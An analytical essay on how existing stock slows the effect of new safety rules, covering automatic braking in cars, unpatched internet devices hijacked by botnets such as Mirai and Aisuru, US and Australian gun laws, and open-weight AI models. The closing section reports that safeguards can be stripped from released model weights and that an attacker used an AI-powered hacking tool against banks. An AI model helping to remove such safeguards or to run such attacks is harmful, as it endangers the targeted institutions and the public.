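This correction assumes that old cars crash no more often per mile than new ones would without automatic braking. The equipped vehicles drive about 1.75 times as far as the others, so the correction would disappear if the older ones caused 1.75 times as many front-to-rear crashes per mile. A gap that large seems unlikely for crashes in general.

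The correction is probably smaller for deaths, because older cars protect their occupants less. The 2025 study of fatal crashes found a risk ratio of 1.31 for the oldest vehicles. If each mile in a vehicle without automatic braking carried 1.31 times the risk of death of a mile in a vehicle with it, equipped vehicles would account for 49% of the risk, halfway between their share of vehicles and their share of miles.

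The fleet's average age has also risen by about 10% in ten years, according to the National Safety Council. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, worries that people are keeping cars without modern safety systems because new ones cost too much, Axios reports. He blames the high prices more on features such as powered tailgates and better sound systems than on safety equipment. The drop in sales during the pandemic also left more old cars in use. New registrations fell by 22% in 2020 and rose by 23% in 2021, but were still 4% below their 2019 level.

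Safety features may make cars last longer. HLDI found that vehicles with stability control stayed in the fleet longer than those without it, as did Honda and Subaru vehicles with effective collision avoidance, perhaps partly because fewer of them are wrecked in crashes. Cars that last longer keep their existing safety features on the road for more years, but they also delay the spread of newer ones, because an owner whose 2023 car survives until 2045 puts off buying a replacement. HLDI left this effect out of its forecasts after finding that small changes in scrapping rates made little difference.

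Counting vehicles therefore understates how quickly automatic braking reduces crashes, but by years, not decades. Even on the mileage estimate, vehicles without it still account for 44% of driving in 2026.

### A retrofit for Hyundai and Kia cars

Upgrading existing cars can also improve an old fleet. Hyundai and Kia began offering their anti-theft software upgrade in February 2023, after a wave of thefts. By August 2024, HLDI had found that the upgrade cut theft rates by more than half, according to CollisionWeek.

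Retrofitting cars can be much faster than replacing them. In those 18 months, ordinary turnover would have replaced only about 7% of the American fleet. A retrofit that reached one owner in ten would have protected a larger share, without anyone having to buy a new car.

But the total drop in thefts of the affected cars depends on how many owners install the upgrade. If it halves thefts of the cars that have it, total thefts fall by 10% when a fifth of owners install it and by 30% when three-fifths do. This assumes that thieves don't switch to cars without the upgrade.

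An invented example shows how thieves switching to other cars can distort a comparison of theft rates. Suppose thieves take 10 of every 1,000 cars a year, and half of the owners then install an upgrade that lowers their rate to 5. If all the thieves it stops give up, the overall rate falls to 7.5, a drop of 25%. If instead two of every five prevented thefts move to cars without the upgrade, the rate for those cars rises to 12. Upgraded cars are then stolen 58% less often than the others, but total thefts have fallen by only 15%. The displaced thefts make the upgrade look more effective by raising the rate for owners without it.

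The companies could reduce thefts by updating the software in cars that people already owned. Most old cars cannot get automatic braking this way because they lack the radar or cameras it needs to detect a vehicle ahead.

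## Internet-connected devices that stay unpatched

Millions of cameras, video recorders and home routers never get security fixes, and criminals have been hijacking such devices in bulk since at least 2016. These devices should be easier to retrofit than cars, because they are already online, most of their security flaws are in software, and a maker could in principle send every unit a fix overnight.

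The hijackers usually want to build a botnet, a network of other people's devices that one operator controls. The operator can order all the devices to send traffic to one website until it stops working, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Many operators rent out their botnets to other criminals, and some attackers demand money to stop.

### Why fixes don't reach the devices

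Many owners don't know that anything is wrong. Malware of this kind usually leaves the device working, as Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) note in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* A hijacked camera, for example, still shows its owner live video. Many people also never change the default password, and according to Ullrich (2017) in *The Mirai Botnet*, some devices don't let them.

Owners who want to update a device depend on its maker. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, traces many flaws to software that chip suppliers bundle with their chips. Device makers build on this software, and often nobody takes responsibility for updating it. In July 2026, Censys found more than 500,000 machines still running Boa, a web server program whose development ended in 2005. Owners generally can't replace Boa because the device accepts only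 complete software packages signed by its maker. Some makers switch off the update mechanism to save on support costs, according to Nokia's *DDoS in 2025*.

Outsiders can't easily help either, because researchers who spot an infected device see only an internet address, and no public record links it to a person. The owner's internet provider knows which household has that address but usually can't tell which of the household's devices is infected. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues describe these obstacles in their 2019 study *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*.

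### The Mirai botnet

Mirai was the first malware to turn such devices into a major threat. Each infected device scanned the internet for others and tried to log in with factory username and password pairs from a list of 62. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) tracked Mirai by recording the scans that reached 4.7 million mostly unused internet addresses. Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and levelled off at 200,000–300,000 in September 2016. It peaked briefly at about 600,000 in late November, then fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

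The November peak came from a new variant that exploited a flaw in home routers. It also knocked more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline, according to Censys. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon afterwards, which Antonakakis and colleagues consider the most likely explanation for the drop that followed. Deutsche Telekom could update the routers and had an urgent reason to do so, but most cameras and recorders had no company in that position.

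### Fast and slow clean-up

Ullrich, who is dean of research at the SANS Technology Institute, a cybersecurity college, estimated how quickly the infections were disappearing. He looked at a year of scans on port 2323, one of the numbered channels through which the original Mirai searched for devices. No single rate of decline fitted the data. Instead, about two-thirds of the infected systems had a half-life of 12 days, and the other third had a half-life of 150 days. The share still infected after t days is therefore:

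share left = 2/3 × 0.5^(t/12) + 1/3 × 0.5^(t/150)

After 30 days, 41% of the infections remain, with 12% in the fast group (2/3 × 0.177) and 29% in the slow group (1/3 × 0.871). After a year, about 6% remain, all in the slow group (1/3 × 0.185).

Data from the first month alone would suggest a much quicker end. A fall to 41% in 30 days corresponds to a constant half-life of about 23 days, and the last column below extends that rate.

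| Days | Fast group | Slow group | Total left | Forecast from the first month alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 12% | 29% | 41% | 41% |
| 90 | 0.4% | 22% | 22% | 7% |
| 365 | 0% | 6% | 6% | 0.002% |

If there were 300,000 infections at the start, a forecast based on the first month's decline would predict about 6 after a year, while Ullrich's two rates would predict about 18,500. The forecast is too low because most of the infections that disappear in the first month belong to the fast group. After three months, nearly all the remaining infections belong to the slow group, so the total falls at the slow group's rate.

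Even the 6% is too optimistic for Mirai as a whole, because later versions made less use of port 2323. A device that a newer version took over could drop out of the count while still infected. Ullrich estimated that more than 100,000 systems in total were infected in September 2017, at least a third of the usual level a year earlier.

The curve also measures infections, not the number of vulnerable devices, and infections could fall to zero without anyone fixing a device. Mirai runs in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removes it, but the password stays the same and Mirai can get back in.

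### What internet providers have achieved

Çetin and colleagues tested whether internet providers can get customers to clean up infected devices. They worked with a European provider that had several million customers and, from November 2017, randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider quarantined 40 of them, limiting them to 41 approved websites, such as webmail and online banking, and showing them a page explaining the problem whenever they tried to browse elsewhere. Another 40 got the same explanation by email only. The remaining 43 heard nothing for 14 days.

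| Group | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine clearly helped, although the groups were small. After 14 days, 3 quarantined customers were still infected, compared with 11 in the group that wasn't notified. Email made no measurable difference, perhaps partly because people overlooked it. Of the emailed customers interviewed later, only half remembered getting the message.

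Most infections disappeared even when nobody told the customer. People restart or unplug devices for many reasons, which would explain why the Mirai infections disappeared but not why they didn't return. When the researchers restarted vulnerable devices in their laboratory and reconnected them, most were reinfected within an hour, and a router was reinfected in less than two minutes. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, only 5 had another infection in the next five months. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference. About 40% of quarantined customers mentioned disconnecting a device, so some of the vulnerable devices may have gone offline.

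Providers have little reason to quarantine customers on a large scale. About half of the quarantined customers phoned the help desk, and a few threatened to cancel their contracts. Most of the benefit went to potential victims elsewhere.

A provider can also block the channels that malware uses to get in, without involving the customer. Noroozian and colleagues studied 342 providers in 83 countries from 2016 to 2020. By the end of the period, more than three-quarters had fewer devices exposed through two of these channels, Telnet and FTP. But after allowing for provider size, country and earlier infections, the researchers found no significant link between this reduction and the number of Mirai infections.

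They did find a link with general network hygiene, meaning how well providers and their customers dealt with other malware and misconfigured equipment. The quarter of providers that did most to reduce other infections of connected devices had Mirai rates 48% lower than the quarter that did least. For infections of ordinary computers, the difference was 29%.

These are correlations, and a provider that cleans up one kind of malware may differ from others in ways the data don't show. Blocking channels may also have prevented some infections. At one Japanese provider, infections and the number of devices reachable by Telnet fell sharply together in early 2018. The researchers suggest that blocking did so little elsewhere because newer versions of Mirai had switched to other channels into the same devices. Quarantine is harder to get around because it acts on the infected household, whatever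 route the malware took.

### Mozi after its takedown

Mozi is a botnet with no central server to seize. Each infected device stores the malware, spreads it to new devices and keeps a list of other infected ones. In late 2023, somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent an update that replaced the malware with a harmless program, and many observers declared Mozi dead.

*MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, monitored what was left of the botnet over ten months in 2025. The study recorded infection attempts at decoy addresses and asked infected devices for their contact lists. It found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day, and the number stayed roughly stable. Earlier studies, using somewhat different methods, had found 10,000–20,000 a day in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

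Nobody seems to be running the Mozi botnet any more. The researchers saw no new versions of the malware and no new instructions, and the most recent flaw the malware exploited dated from 2022. Half of the infections they observed lasted less than about ten hours. Mozi must therefore infect thousands of devices every day to stay the same size, and it has probably infected many of them before. The update had removed the malware but left the devices vulnerable, so the remaining copies could spread to them again.

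Some of the vulnerable devices may also be newly connected. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani provider rose from 4 to 1,014, mostly through a flaw in old Netgear routers. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that someone had put old or discontinued equipment into service. Replacing an old router may not take it out of use, because someone in another country may start using it.

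Mozi now does little beyond spreading itself, but the infected devices still follow the instructions Mozi's creators left behind. The researchers warn that the creators could start using the devices again.

### Aisuru and the operation of March 2026

Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai, appeared in late 2024 and was launching record-breaking attacks by mid-2025, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026). In October 2025, its operators used it to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, which could also reach devices behind a home network's firewall.

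On March 19, 2026, American investigators seized internet domains and servers that controlled these two botnets and two others, JackSkid and Mossad. Together, the four had hijacked more than three million devices, and some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Police in Canada and Germany took action against suspected operators the same day. The operation aimed to cut the operators off from the devices, which remained in people's homes with the same flaws.

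Censys reports that only 9% of Aisuru's known control servers survived the operation, but that within four months the number of known servers had more than doubled from its level before the operation. The count comes from a public database to which anyone in the security community can contribute, and Censys treats it only as a sign of direction. It covers servers, not hijacked devices, so it doesn't show that Aisuru doubled in size. The network operator Arelion linked Aisuru to more than 500,000 devices (Tarre, 2026, *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic*), though some of Arelion's data may predate the operation.

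Nokia's *One year later* (2026) reports that the number of devices taking part in attacks each day rose from about 1 million to 8–9 million over the year to June 2026. Censys' account of Kimwolf wrongly describes this as the rise after the takedown, though about nine months of that year came before it. The Justice Department names the Defense Criminal Investigative Service as the lead investigator, with the FBI assisting, but Censys credits the takedown to the FBI.

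Nokia, which took part in the operation and sells protection against such attacks, says that Kimwolf is no longer active and record-breaking attacks have become less frequent. But more than 20 smaller botnets have replaced it, and they launch at least as many attacks a day. They compete for the same devices, so a typical attack now uses 20,000–30,000 of them instead of hundreds of thousands. The operation seems to have made the largest attacks harder to mount without reducing the number of devices available for smaller ones.

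That number is growing, partly because some new devices are sold with a backdoor installed at the factory. Nokia found such backdoors in cheap streaming boxes and digital picture frames. It estimates that most of the devices hijacked before the operation are still compromised.

Internet providers can limit the damage from infected devices by blocking traffic between them and the servers that control them. The devices stay infected but no longer receive commands. When a Latin American provider began doing this in May 2026, its outgoing attack traffic immediately fell by about a terabit per second, according to Nokia. Like seizing the servers, blocking works only until the servers' operators set up new ones, so the provider has to keep its list of servers up to date.

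### What the law requires for devices already sold

The main British law on the subject is the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, whose rules for consumer devices took effect on April 29, 2024. They ban default passwords that are the same on every unit, the weakness that Mirai first exploited. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and say how long they will provide security updates, but the law sets no minimum for that period. The rules cover only devices supplied since they took effect, so the maker of a camera that a family bought in 2020 doesn't have to change its password or resume updates.

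Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makers must meet security requirements before they sell a connected product in the EU from December 11, 2027, and must then fix its flaws for a support period of normally at least five years. Units that reached the EU market before that date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The exemption covers individual units, not designs, so a maker can't keep producing an insecure old model for European customers.

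The Act's reporting duties do cover older products, and they have applied since September 11, 2026. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in one of its products must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also report severe security incidents, and it must tell affected users about the problem and any steps they can take to protect themselves. The duty to fix flaws does not cover the exempt units, so a maker may have to report that criminals are hijacking its ten-year-old cameras without having to issue a patch. It may also be unable to warn many of the owners directly, because it often doesn't know who they are.

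The United States requires less. Its 2020 federal law covers only devices the government buys, and a federal security label for consumer products is voluntary, according to Censys.

Over time, the European rules should make the devices in use in Europe more secure, although a device can still outlast its support period, and attacks cross borders. When Antonakakis and colleagues located Mirai's infections in September 2016, Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5% of them, and no EU country was among the top ten. European rules can help in countries outside Europe only if makers sell the same improved products there.

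### Who pays for an old device

Someone who replaces a working but vulnerable camera pays for the new one, while the benefit goes to strangers whose websites the old one might have attacked. A driver who buys a car with automatic braking, by contrast, gets much of the benefit. Replacing one camera also prevents very little harm. If 100,000 devices take part in an attack that costs its victim $50,000, each accounts for 50 cents of the damage on average, and removing one barely changes the attack.

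Quarantine makes the infection the owner's problem too, since the household loses most of its internet access until somebody acts. This may be partly why it worked in Çetin and colleagues' trial when email did not, though it was also hard for customers to miss.

Replacing vulnerable devices also reduces the harm less directly than replacing cars does. An attacker who needs 100,000 devices and can choose from three million will still find enough after owners have replaced half of them. Replacement does help when several attackers compete for devices, because a device that one attacker controls is usually unavailable to the others. Mirai, for example, shut down rival malware on the devices it infected. As the number of vulnerable devices falls, the largest botnets should therefore shrink well before attacks stop.

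But faster internet connections let each remaining device send more attack traffic. In October 2016, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company whose servers help browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable. Censys puts the attack at about 1 terabit per second, and Antonakakis and colleagues linked 107,500 internet addresses to it, so each device sent about 9 megabits per second on average. In late 2024, according to Nokia, a botnet of roughly 100,000 video recorders produced about 6 terabits per second, or 60 megabits each. At that rate, the 18,500 devices that remain after a year on Ullrich's curve could send 1.1 terabits per second, slightly more than the attack on Dyn.

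## Firearms and bans that exempt existing stock

From 1994 to 2004, the United States in effect tested a law that restricted new guns but exempted existing ones.

### The ban of 1994 and what it exempted

On September 13, 1994, the federal government banned assault weapons for ten years. The law defined these as certain semiautomatic guns (which fire one bullet per trigger pull and reload themselves) with military-style features such as folding stocks. It also banned large-capacity magazines, which hold more than ten rounds of ammunition. Guns and magazines made before that date stayed legal to own and sell.

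*An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), an evaluation for the US Justice Department's research institute, estimated that the ban exempted more than 1.5 million existing assault weapons. Industry sources estimated that at least 25 million exempt magazines were available in 1995. Importers brought in another 4.7 million pre-ban magazines from 1995 through 2000, which increased the supply by almost a fifth, before allowing for any that broke.

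The approaching ban also enlarged the stock of weapons, because exempting everything made before a certain date gives makers a reason to produce more before then. The leading American makers produced about 100,000 assault weapons a year from 1989 through 1993, and more than twice as many in 1994, as Congress debated the law.

Makers could also sell close substitutes. Removing a flash hider or a bayonet mount was often enough to make a banned design legal. Intratec made the TEC-9 pistol, the assault weapon criminals used most. It brought out a nearly identical model, the AB-10 (AB for "after ban"), which still accepted the old 32-round magazines. While drafting the law, legislators had dropped a ban on "substantial substitutes" and a requirement to register later sales of the exempt guns.

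### Prices and production after the ban

If a stock can't grow and demand doesn't fall, prices should rise, and some criminals will be unable or unwilling to pay. Koper and colleagues looked for this effect in a widely used price guide. Assault rifle prices rose by 16% from 1993 to 1994 and by another 13% in 1995, but by 1996 they had returned to their earlier level, and they stayed there for the rest of the decade. Prices apparently fell because the extra rifles produced in 1994 had satisfied demand from speculators.

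Annual prices of assault pistols barely changed, although an earlier study by the same team found that one brand's price had briefly risen by up to 47%. Other cheap handguns popular with criminals became 13% cheaper between 1994 and 1999, so relative to those guns, an assault pistol cost about 13% more in 1999 than when the ban began.

Rifle buyers and pistol buyers also responded differently to the legal substitutes. Makers produced 80% fewer modified pistols in 1996–97 than originals in 1993–94, while production of all handguns fell 47%. Production of the modified rifles halved at first but then more than doubled, and in 1999 it exceeded the 1994 production of assault rifles. Most rifle buyers wanted a gun for hunting or sport and did not need a bayonet mount.

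### Fewer assault pistols, but no fewer large magazines

Before the ban, assault weapons made up no more than 8% of the guns used in crime, and about 2% according to most studies. After the ban, their share fell by 17% to 72% in all six cities that Koper and colleagues examined. Most of the decline came from assault pistols. There was no clear decline for assault rifles, but a change would be hard to detect because criminals rarely used them and police records often don't distinguish a banned rifle from its legal successor.

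Large magazines were much more common in crime. Guns equipped with them made up 14–26% of crime guns before the ban, and in the four cities with data, that share held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s. The researchers think this was probably because the stock of exempt magazines was immense and imports added to it.

A criminal who could no longer find a TEC-9 could put a large pre-ban magazine into an ordinary pistol that the ban did not cover. In terms of the earlier misuse model, the unguarded alternative was nearly as good as the banned product and easy to get. If assault weapons fell by 72% from a 2% share of crime guns, the ban changed the weapon in only about 1.4% of gun crimes, and many of those criminals may still have used a large magazine.

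There were about 17 exempt magazines for every exempt assault weapon, which helps explain the difference. Dealers also had to record gun sales but not magazine sales, and military surplus magazines fitted many civilian rifles.

### Whether the ban failed or ran out of time

Koper and colleagues had expected any effect on violence to be gradual, because criminals could keep using the exempt weapons and magazines until these became scarce. They also expected it to be small. Only 3% of handgun shootings in one city involved more than ten shots, and those shootings accounted for almost 5% of the people hit. Eliminating every large magazine there could therefore have spared at most about 5% of gunshot victims, and probably fewer, since some would have been shot anyway. Halving criminals' use of large magazines would have spared at most about 2.5%.

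An effect of that size is very hard to detect when gun crime is changing for other reasons, as it was in the 1990s. The gun murder rate fell in 1995 by more than the researchers thought the ban could explain. They concluded that they could not clearly credit the ban with any of the decline, and that even if Congress renewed it, the effect might be too small to measure reliably.

Early results can't show whether a ban is ineffective or just hasn't reduced the existing stock yet, though critics often take them as proof that this ban failed. If the ban was merely slow, criminals' use of large magazines should have started to fall once the stock shrank, and risen again after the ban expired in September 2004.

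Data from Virginia are consistent with a delayed effect. In a 2013 book chapter, Koper reported that guns with large magazines made up 13–16% of the guns police recovered there from 1994 through 2000. The share fell to 9% by 2004, then rose to 20% by 2010. These data cover only one state and don't show that fewer people were shot, and part of the later rise may reflect a growing preference for larger pistols. Still, they suggest that the exemption delayed the ban's effect on magazines by about six years, leaving only about four years before the law expired.

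### The dispute over mass shootings

Large magazines should matter most when someone fires many shots at a crowd. The best evidence for banning them is probably *The Effect of Large-Capacity Magazine Bans on High-Fatality Mass Shootings* (Klarevas, Conner and Hemenway, 2019), which covers 69 shootings from 1990 to 2017 in which at least six victims died. Attacks with large magazines killed 62% more people on average. Shootings this deadly were more than twice as frequent where there was no magazine ban, and annual deaths from them were more than three times as high.

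Its main weakness is the small sample of 69 shootings nationwide in 28 years, so a handful of attacks can change the result. People who intend to kill many victims may also choose larger magazines, in which case some of the 62% reflects their intentions rather than their equipment. States with bans also differ from other states in many ways, and a statistical model cannot capture all of them.

In a Supreme Court brief opposing the bans, *Brief of Professor Gary Kleck and FPC Action Foundation as Amici Curiae*, the criminologist Gary Kleck and a gun-rights foundation argue that attackers rarely fire enough rounds for magazine size to matter. They also dispute the claim by supporters of bans that people can escape or fight back while a shooter reloads, arguing that reloading often causes no meaningful pause and that bystanders almost never use one. They cite, among other research, Moody's 2015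 working paper *Large Capacity Magazines and Homicide*.

Studies of homicide in general cannot settle the question, however. If the largest plausible effect is a few percent of gunshot victims, a study will probably find nothing even if the ban works. The effect on mass shootings should be larger, but there are few cases to study. In the 2024 edition of its evidence review, RAND, an American research institute, reflected this by rating the evidence that magazine bans reduce mass shootings as limited and the evidence on assault weapon bans as inconclusive. Kleck cites a January 2026 update of the review in arguing that nobody has shown magazine bans to reduce violence, which is a weaker claim than saying that they don't reduce it.

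The federal ban should have been especially weak against mass shooters who had time to plan, because an attacker needs only a few magazines and shops could still sell pre-ban ones. Either higher prices and extra searching deterred more attackers than one would expect, or much of the difference that Klarevas and colleagues found has another cause.

### How soon after sale guns turn up in crime

Criminals don't draw guns evenly from the whole stock, so rules for new guns may have an effect sooner than the decades that a count of all guns suggests. Evidence for this comes from gun traces by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). After police recover a gun, the ATF traces it from its maker to its first retail buyer. The time between that sale and the recovery is the gun's "time to crime".

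Koper and colleagues quote ATF figures for 17 cities in the 1990s. The ranges below show how much the cities differed.

| Age of the person police took the gun from | Guns first sold less than three years earlier |
|---|---|
| Under 18 | 22–43% |
| 18–24 | 30–54% |
| Over 24 | 25–46% |

The same researchers' figures allow a rough estimate of how common recently sold guns were among all civilian guns. They cite an estimate of 1 million assault weapons around 1990, about 0.5% of civilian guns, which implies a stock of about 200 million. The 500,000 assault weapons made from 1989 through 1993 were about 2.5% of American gun production, which implies about 4 million guns a year. Three years of production was therefore about 6% of the stock. Even if imports raised that to 9%, recently sold guns were two to six times as common among traced guns as among all civilian guns.

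The share is even larger in more recent data from ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment*, which reported that 54% of the crime guns traced in 2021 had first been sold within the previous three years. Record gun sales in 2020 and 2021 explain part of this, because they made new guns more common everywhere.

### What the traces leave out

Traced guns are a poor sample of crime guns. Police request traces voluntarily, and some departments request none. Koper and colleagues report that in 1994 police requested traces for 27% of gun homicides but 1% of gun robberies and assaults. Most of the guns police recover come from cases of illegal possession or carrying, and at most a quarter are linked to violence.

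Several of the omissions make crime guns look newer than they are. For much of the 1990s, ATF generally didn't trace guns more than five to ten years old without a special reason. Guns sold before 1968 are hard to trace because dealers did not have to keep records. ATF also couldn't trace military surplus weapons or guns without a legible serial number.

These gaps probably don't explain the whole pattern. Suppose police trace half the guns they recover, and 40% of the traced guns were recovered less than three years after sale. Even if every untraced gun is old, recent guns make up 20% of those recovered, more than twice their share of the stock. At the bottom of the cities' range, though, the same correction would reduce 22% to 11%, close to the share of recent guns in the stock.

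### What recent sales imply for new rules

If guns used in crime are disproportionately new, a rule on new sales can affect crime long before it covers most of the stock. After three years, a safeguard on every new gun would cover 6–9% of all guns but perhaps 20–40% of crime guns. How much crime it would prevent depends on whether the people it blocks turn to older guns.

Before the 1993 Brady Act introduced national background checks on buyers at licensed dealers, up to 21% of adult gun offenders had got their guns from such dealers. That share later fell to 14%, which Koper and colleagues attribute to the checks and to stricter licensing of dealers. But these figures cover only offenders who got a gun, so many of the people the checks blocked may have switched to private sellers, whom federal law did not require to run checks.

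Existing guns can also be hard for some people to get. In places with strict laws and few gun owners, street prices can be three to six times the legal retail price. A gun locked in a hunter's cabinet is part of the installed base, but a teenager in another state can't easily get it.

Time to crime also differs slightly from a gun's age, because it starts at the first retail sale. The 1994 exemption depended on the date of manufacture, so a pistol made in August 1994 and first sold in 1998 would count as a recent gun in a 1999 trace, although the ban had never applied to it. Because dealers could keep selling what makers had stockpiled, the law worked much more slowly than the tracing figures seem to suggest. A ban on all retail sales, including old stock, would have acted sooner. The figures also don't cover magazines, whose sales leave no federal records to trace.

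### Stricter exemptions in the states

Most states that now ban assault weapons restrict exempt weapons more than the federal law did. The table is based on the Vermont Legislative Research Service's *Bans on Assault Weapons and Large Capacity Magazines*, which compared the laws in late 2025.

| Rule for weapons owned before the ban | Where |
|---|---|
| No exemption | District of Columbia |
| Owners must register them and may not transfer them | California, Connecticut, Hawaii (pistols only), Illinois, New York |
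| No registration, but owners may not transfer them | Maryland, Rhode Island |
| Owners may transfer them only to family | Delaware |
| Owners need registration and a licence but may transfer them | Massachusetts, New Jersey |
| No conditions | Washington |

A ban on transfers closes the legal second-hand market for exempt weapons and eventually eliminates the legal stock, though that may take half a century. Owners can keep their weapons but cannot lawfully transfer them to anyone else in the state, so the stock shrinks as owners die, move away or give weapons up. Under the federal ban, by contrast, an exempt rifle could change hands any number of times.

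These rules are harder to apply to magazines, which usually have no serial numbers. A police officer who finds a 30-round magazine often cannot tell whether its owner bought it before the ban.

### Australia's buyback

Australia removed existing guns instead of exempting them. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, its governments banned most semiautomatic rifles and shotguns, along with pump-action shotguns, and required owners to sell them to the state. Owners surrendered about 650,000 guns, roughly a fifth of the national stock. A fifth of the American stock at the time would have been about 40 million guns, whereas the assault weapons exempted by the 1994 US ban were less than 1% of all American guns.

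Estimates of how Australia's gun buyback affected deaths vary widely. Leigh and Neill (2010), in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, compared states where residents had handed in more guns with states where they had handed in fewer. They estimated that the buyback cut firearm suicides by almost 80%, with no significant change in suicides by other means. Their estimate for firearm homicides was similar but much less precise. Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, compared deaths with earlier trends and found no effect on homicide.

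If every gun carried the same risk, removing a fifth of the guns should cut firearm suicides by a fifth. Households are probably a better measure, since someone who gives up one of two guns still has the other. Leigh and Neill report that the buyback nearly halved the number of households with a gun. Even that would explain a fall of about 50%, not 80%. The rest may come from the stricter licensing and storage rules that Australia introduced at the same time, or from chance.

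The clearest change was in mass shootings. Chapman, Alpers and Jones (2016), in *Association Between Gun Law Reforms and Intentional Firearm Deaths in Australia*, counted 13 mass shootings in which at least five people died in the 18 years up to Port Arthur, and none in the 20 years after it. Firearm deaths also fell faster after 1996, but suicides and homicides by other means did too, so the researchers did not attribute the faster fall to the new laws.

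The stock later grew back. After gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in December 2025, the government said Australians owned more than four million guns, more than before Port Arthur, and announced another buyback. There were still fewer guns per person than in 1996, because the population had grown by about half. Many of the newer guns were of types that the 1996 rules allow, so the total is a poor measure of how many semiautomatic rifles had returned.

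### Safety features for new handguns

Since 2007, California has required new models of semiautomatic pistol to have an indicator that shows when a round is in the chamber and a mechanism that prevents firing when the magazine is out. In 2013 it added microstamping, which marks each fired cartridge with a code that identifies the gun. Models already on the state's approved list did not need any of these features.

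Makers mostly kept selling the old models. In *Boland v. Bonta*, a 2023 case about these rules, a federal judge found that makers had introduced very few pistols with the first two features, and that California had approved no new semiautomatic models since the microstamping rule began. Makers said microstamping was not practical. Shops were selling newly made pistols with designs more than 15 years old.

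The 1994 federal ban exempted only units already made, but California exempted existing pistol designs, so makers could keep adding to the exempt stock for as long as people bought the old models. California's rule was meant to improve new pistols, but it partly kept improved ones off the market.

A New Jersey law had a similar effect before it applied. Passed in 2002, it would have required nearly all new handguns sold in the state to be "smart guns", which fire only for an authorised user, starting three years after the first smart gun went on sale anywhere in the country. Gun-rights supporters therefore pressed shops in other states not to stock smart guns. In 2019, New Jersey replaced the rule with one that only requires dealers to offer smart guns alongside other guns.

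Even a feature that makers readily adopted would reduce accidents slowly. In 1991, the investigative office of the US Congress estimated that loaded-chamber indicators could prevent 23% of accidental gun deaths. Suppose every new gun had one, Americans added 4 million guns a year to a stock of 200 million, and no old guns wore out. After ten years, 17% of guns would have the indicator. If all guns were equally likely to be involved in an accident, accidental gun deaths would fall by only about 4%. Tracing data are not a reason to expect faster progress, because they cover guns that police recover from suspected offenders, and accidents can involve guns that have been kept at home for decades.

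### Existing ownership as a legal argument

As of December 2026, federal appeals courts disagree about whether American states may ban large magazines. In July, the appeals court for New Jersey struck down that state's bans on assault firearms and on magazines of more than ten rounds. It was the first federal appeals court to strike down such a state ban, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court rules that New Jersey's assault weapons ban is unconstitutional* (2026). A week earlier, another appeals court had upheld an Illinois law that covers both, as Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Ill. Ban On AR-15s, High-Capacity Magazines* reports.

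The Supreme Court heard two cases on December 2, from Connecticut and from Cook County, Illinois, and the justices seemed split, according to AP (2026). Both cases concern AR-15s and similar semiautomatic rifles, so a ruling may leave the question of magazine bans open, although its reasoning will probably affect them. A challenge to California's magazine ban was still pending at the Supreme Court when Kleck filed his brief in September. The justices were also due on December 11 to discuss a petition about New Jersey's ban on AR-15s and similar weapons, according to Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 11/30/2026* (2026).

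The size of the existing stock is part of the legal dispute over bans. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that challengers have a strong argument that the Constitution protects AR-15s because millions of Americans own them, which puts them in "common use" (quoted in Walsh 2026, *Supreme Court considers whether bans on semiautomatic rifles violate Second Amendment*). Kleck similarly argues that most magazines that legislatures call "large" should be called standard, because they are the strong majority in circulation. If the Court accepts the common-use argument, a legislature that waits while makers sell millions of a new weapon may lose the power to ban further sales.

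## AI models that have already been released

When a law stops production of a gun but exempts existing ones, those guns can eventually become scarce because owners lose, break or surrender them. Open-weight models don't become scarce in this way, because anyone can copy one at almost no cost and the copies don't wear out.

### Why the stock of copies doesn't shrink

A released model can keep spreading after its developer or a website stops offering it. When Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the risk of misuse from releasing a dangerous model's weights as persistent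 and irreversible. Anyone who has the weights can also remove many of the safeguards built into the model.

The share of copies with safeguards is a poor guide to misuse, because an attacker needs only one copy without them. The misuse formula's h(U), the harm an attacker could do with the most capable unguarded model, is a better guide.

Attackers don't always use the most capable open-weight model. In a report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. By then, US government testers had identified GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, as the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks. The attacker either didn't need GLM-5.3 or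 hadn't switched to it yet.

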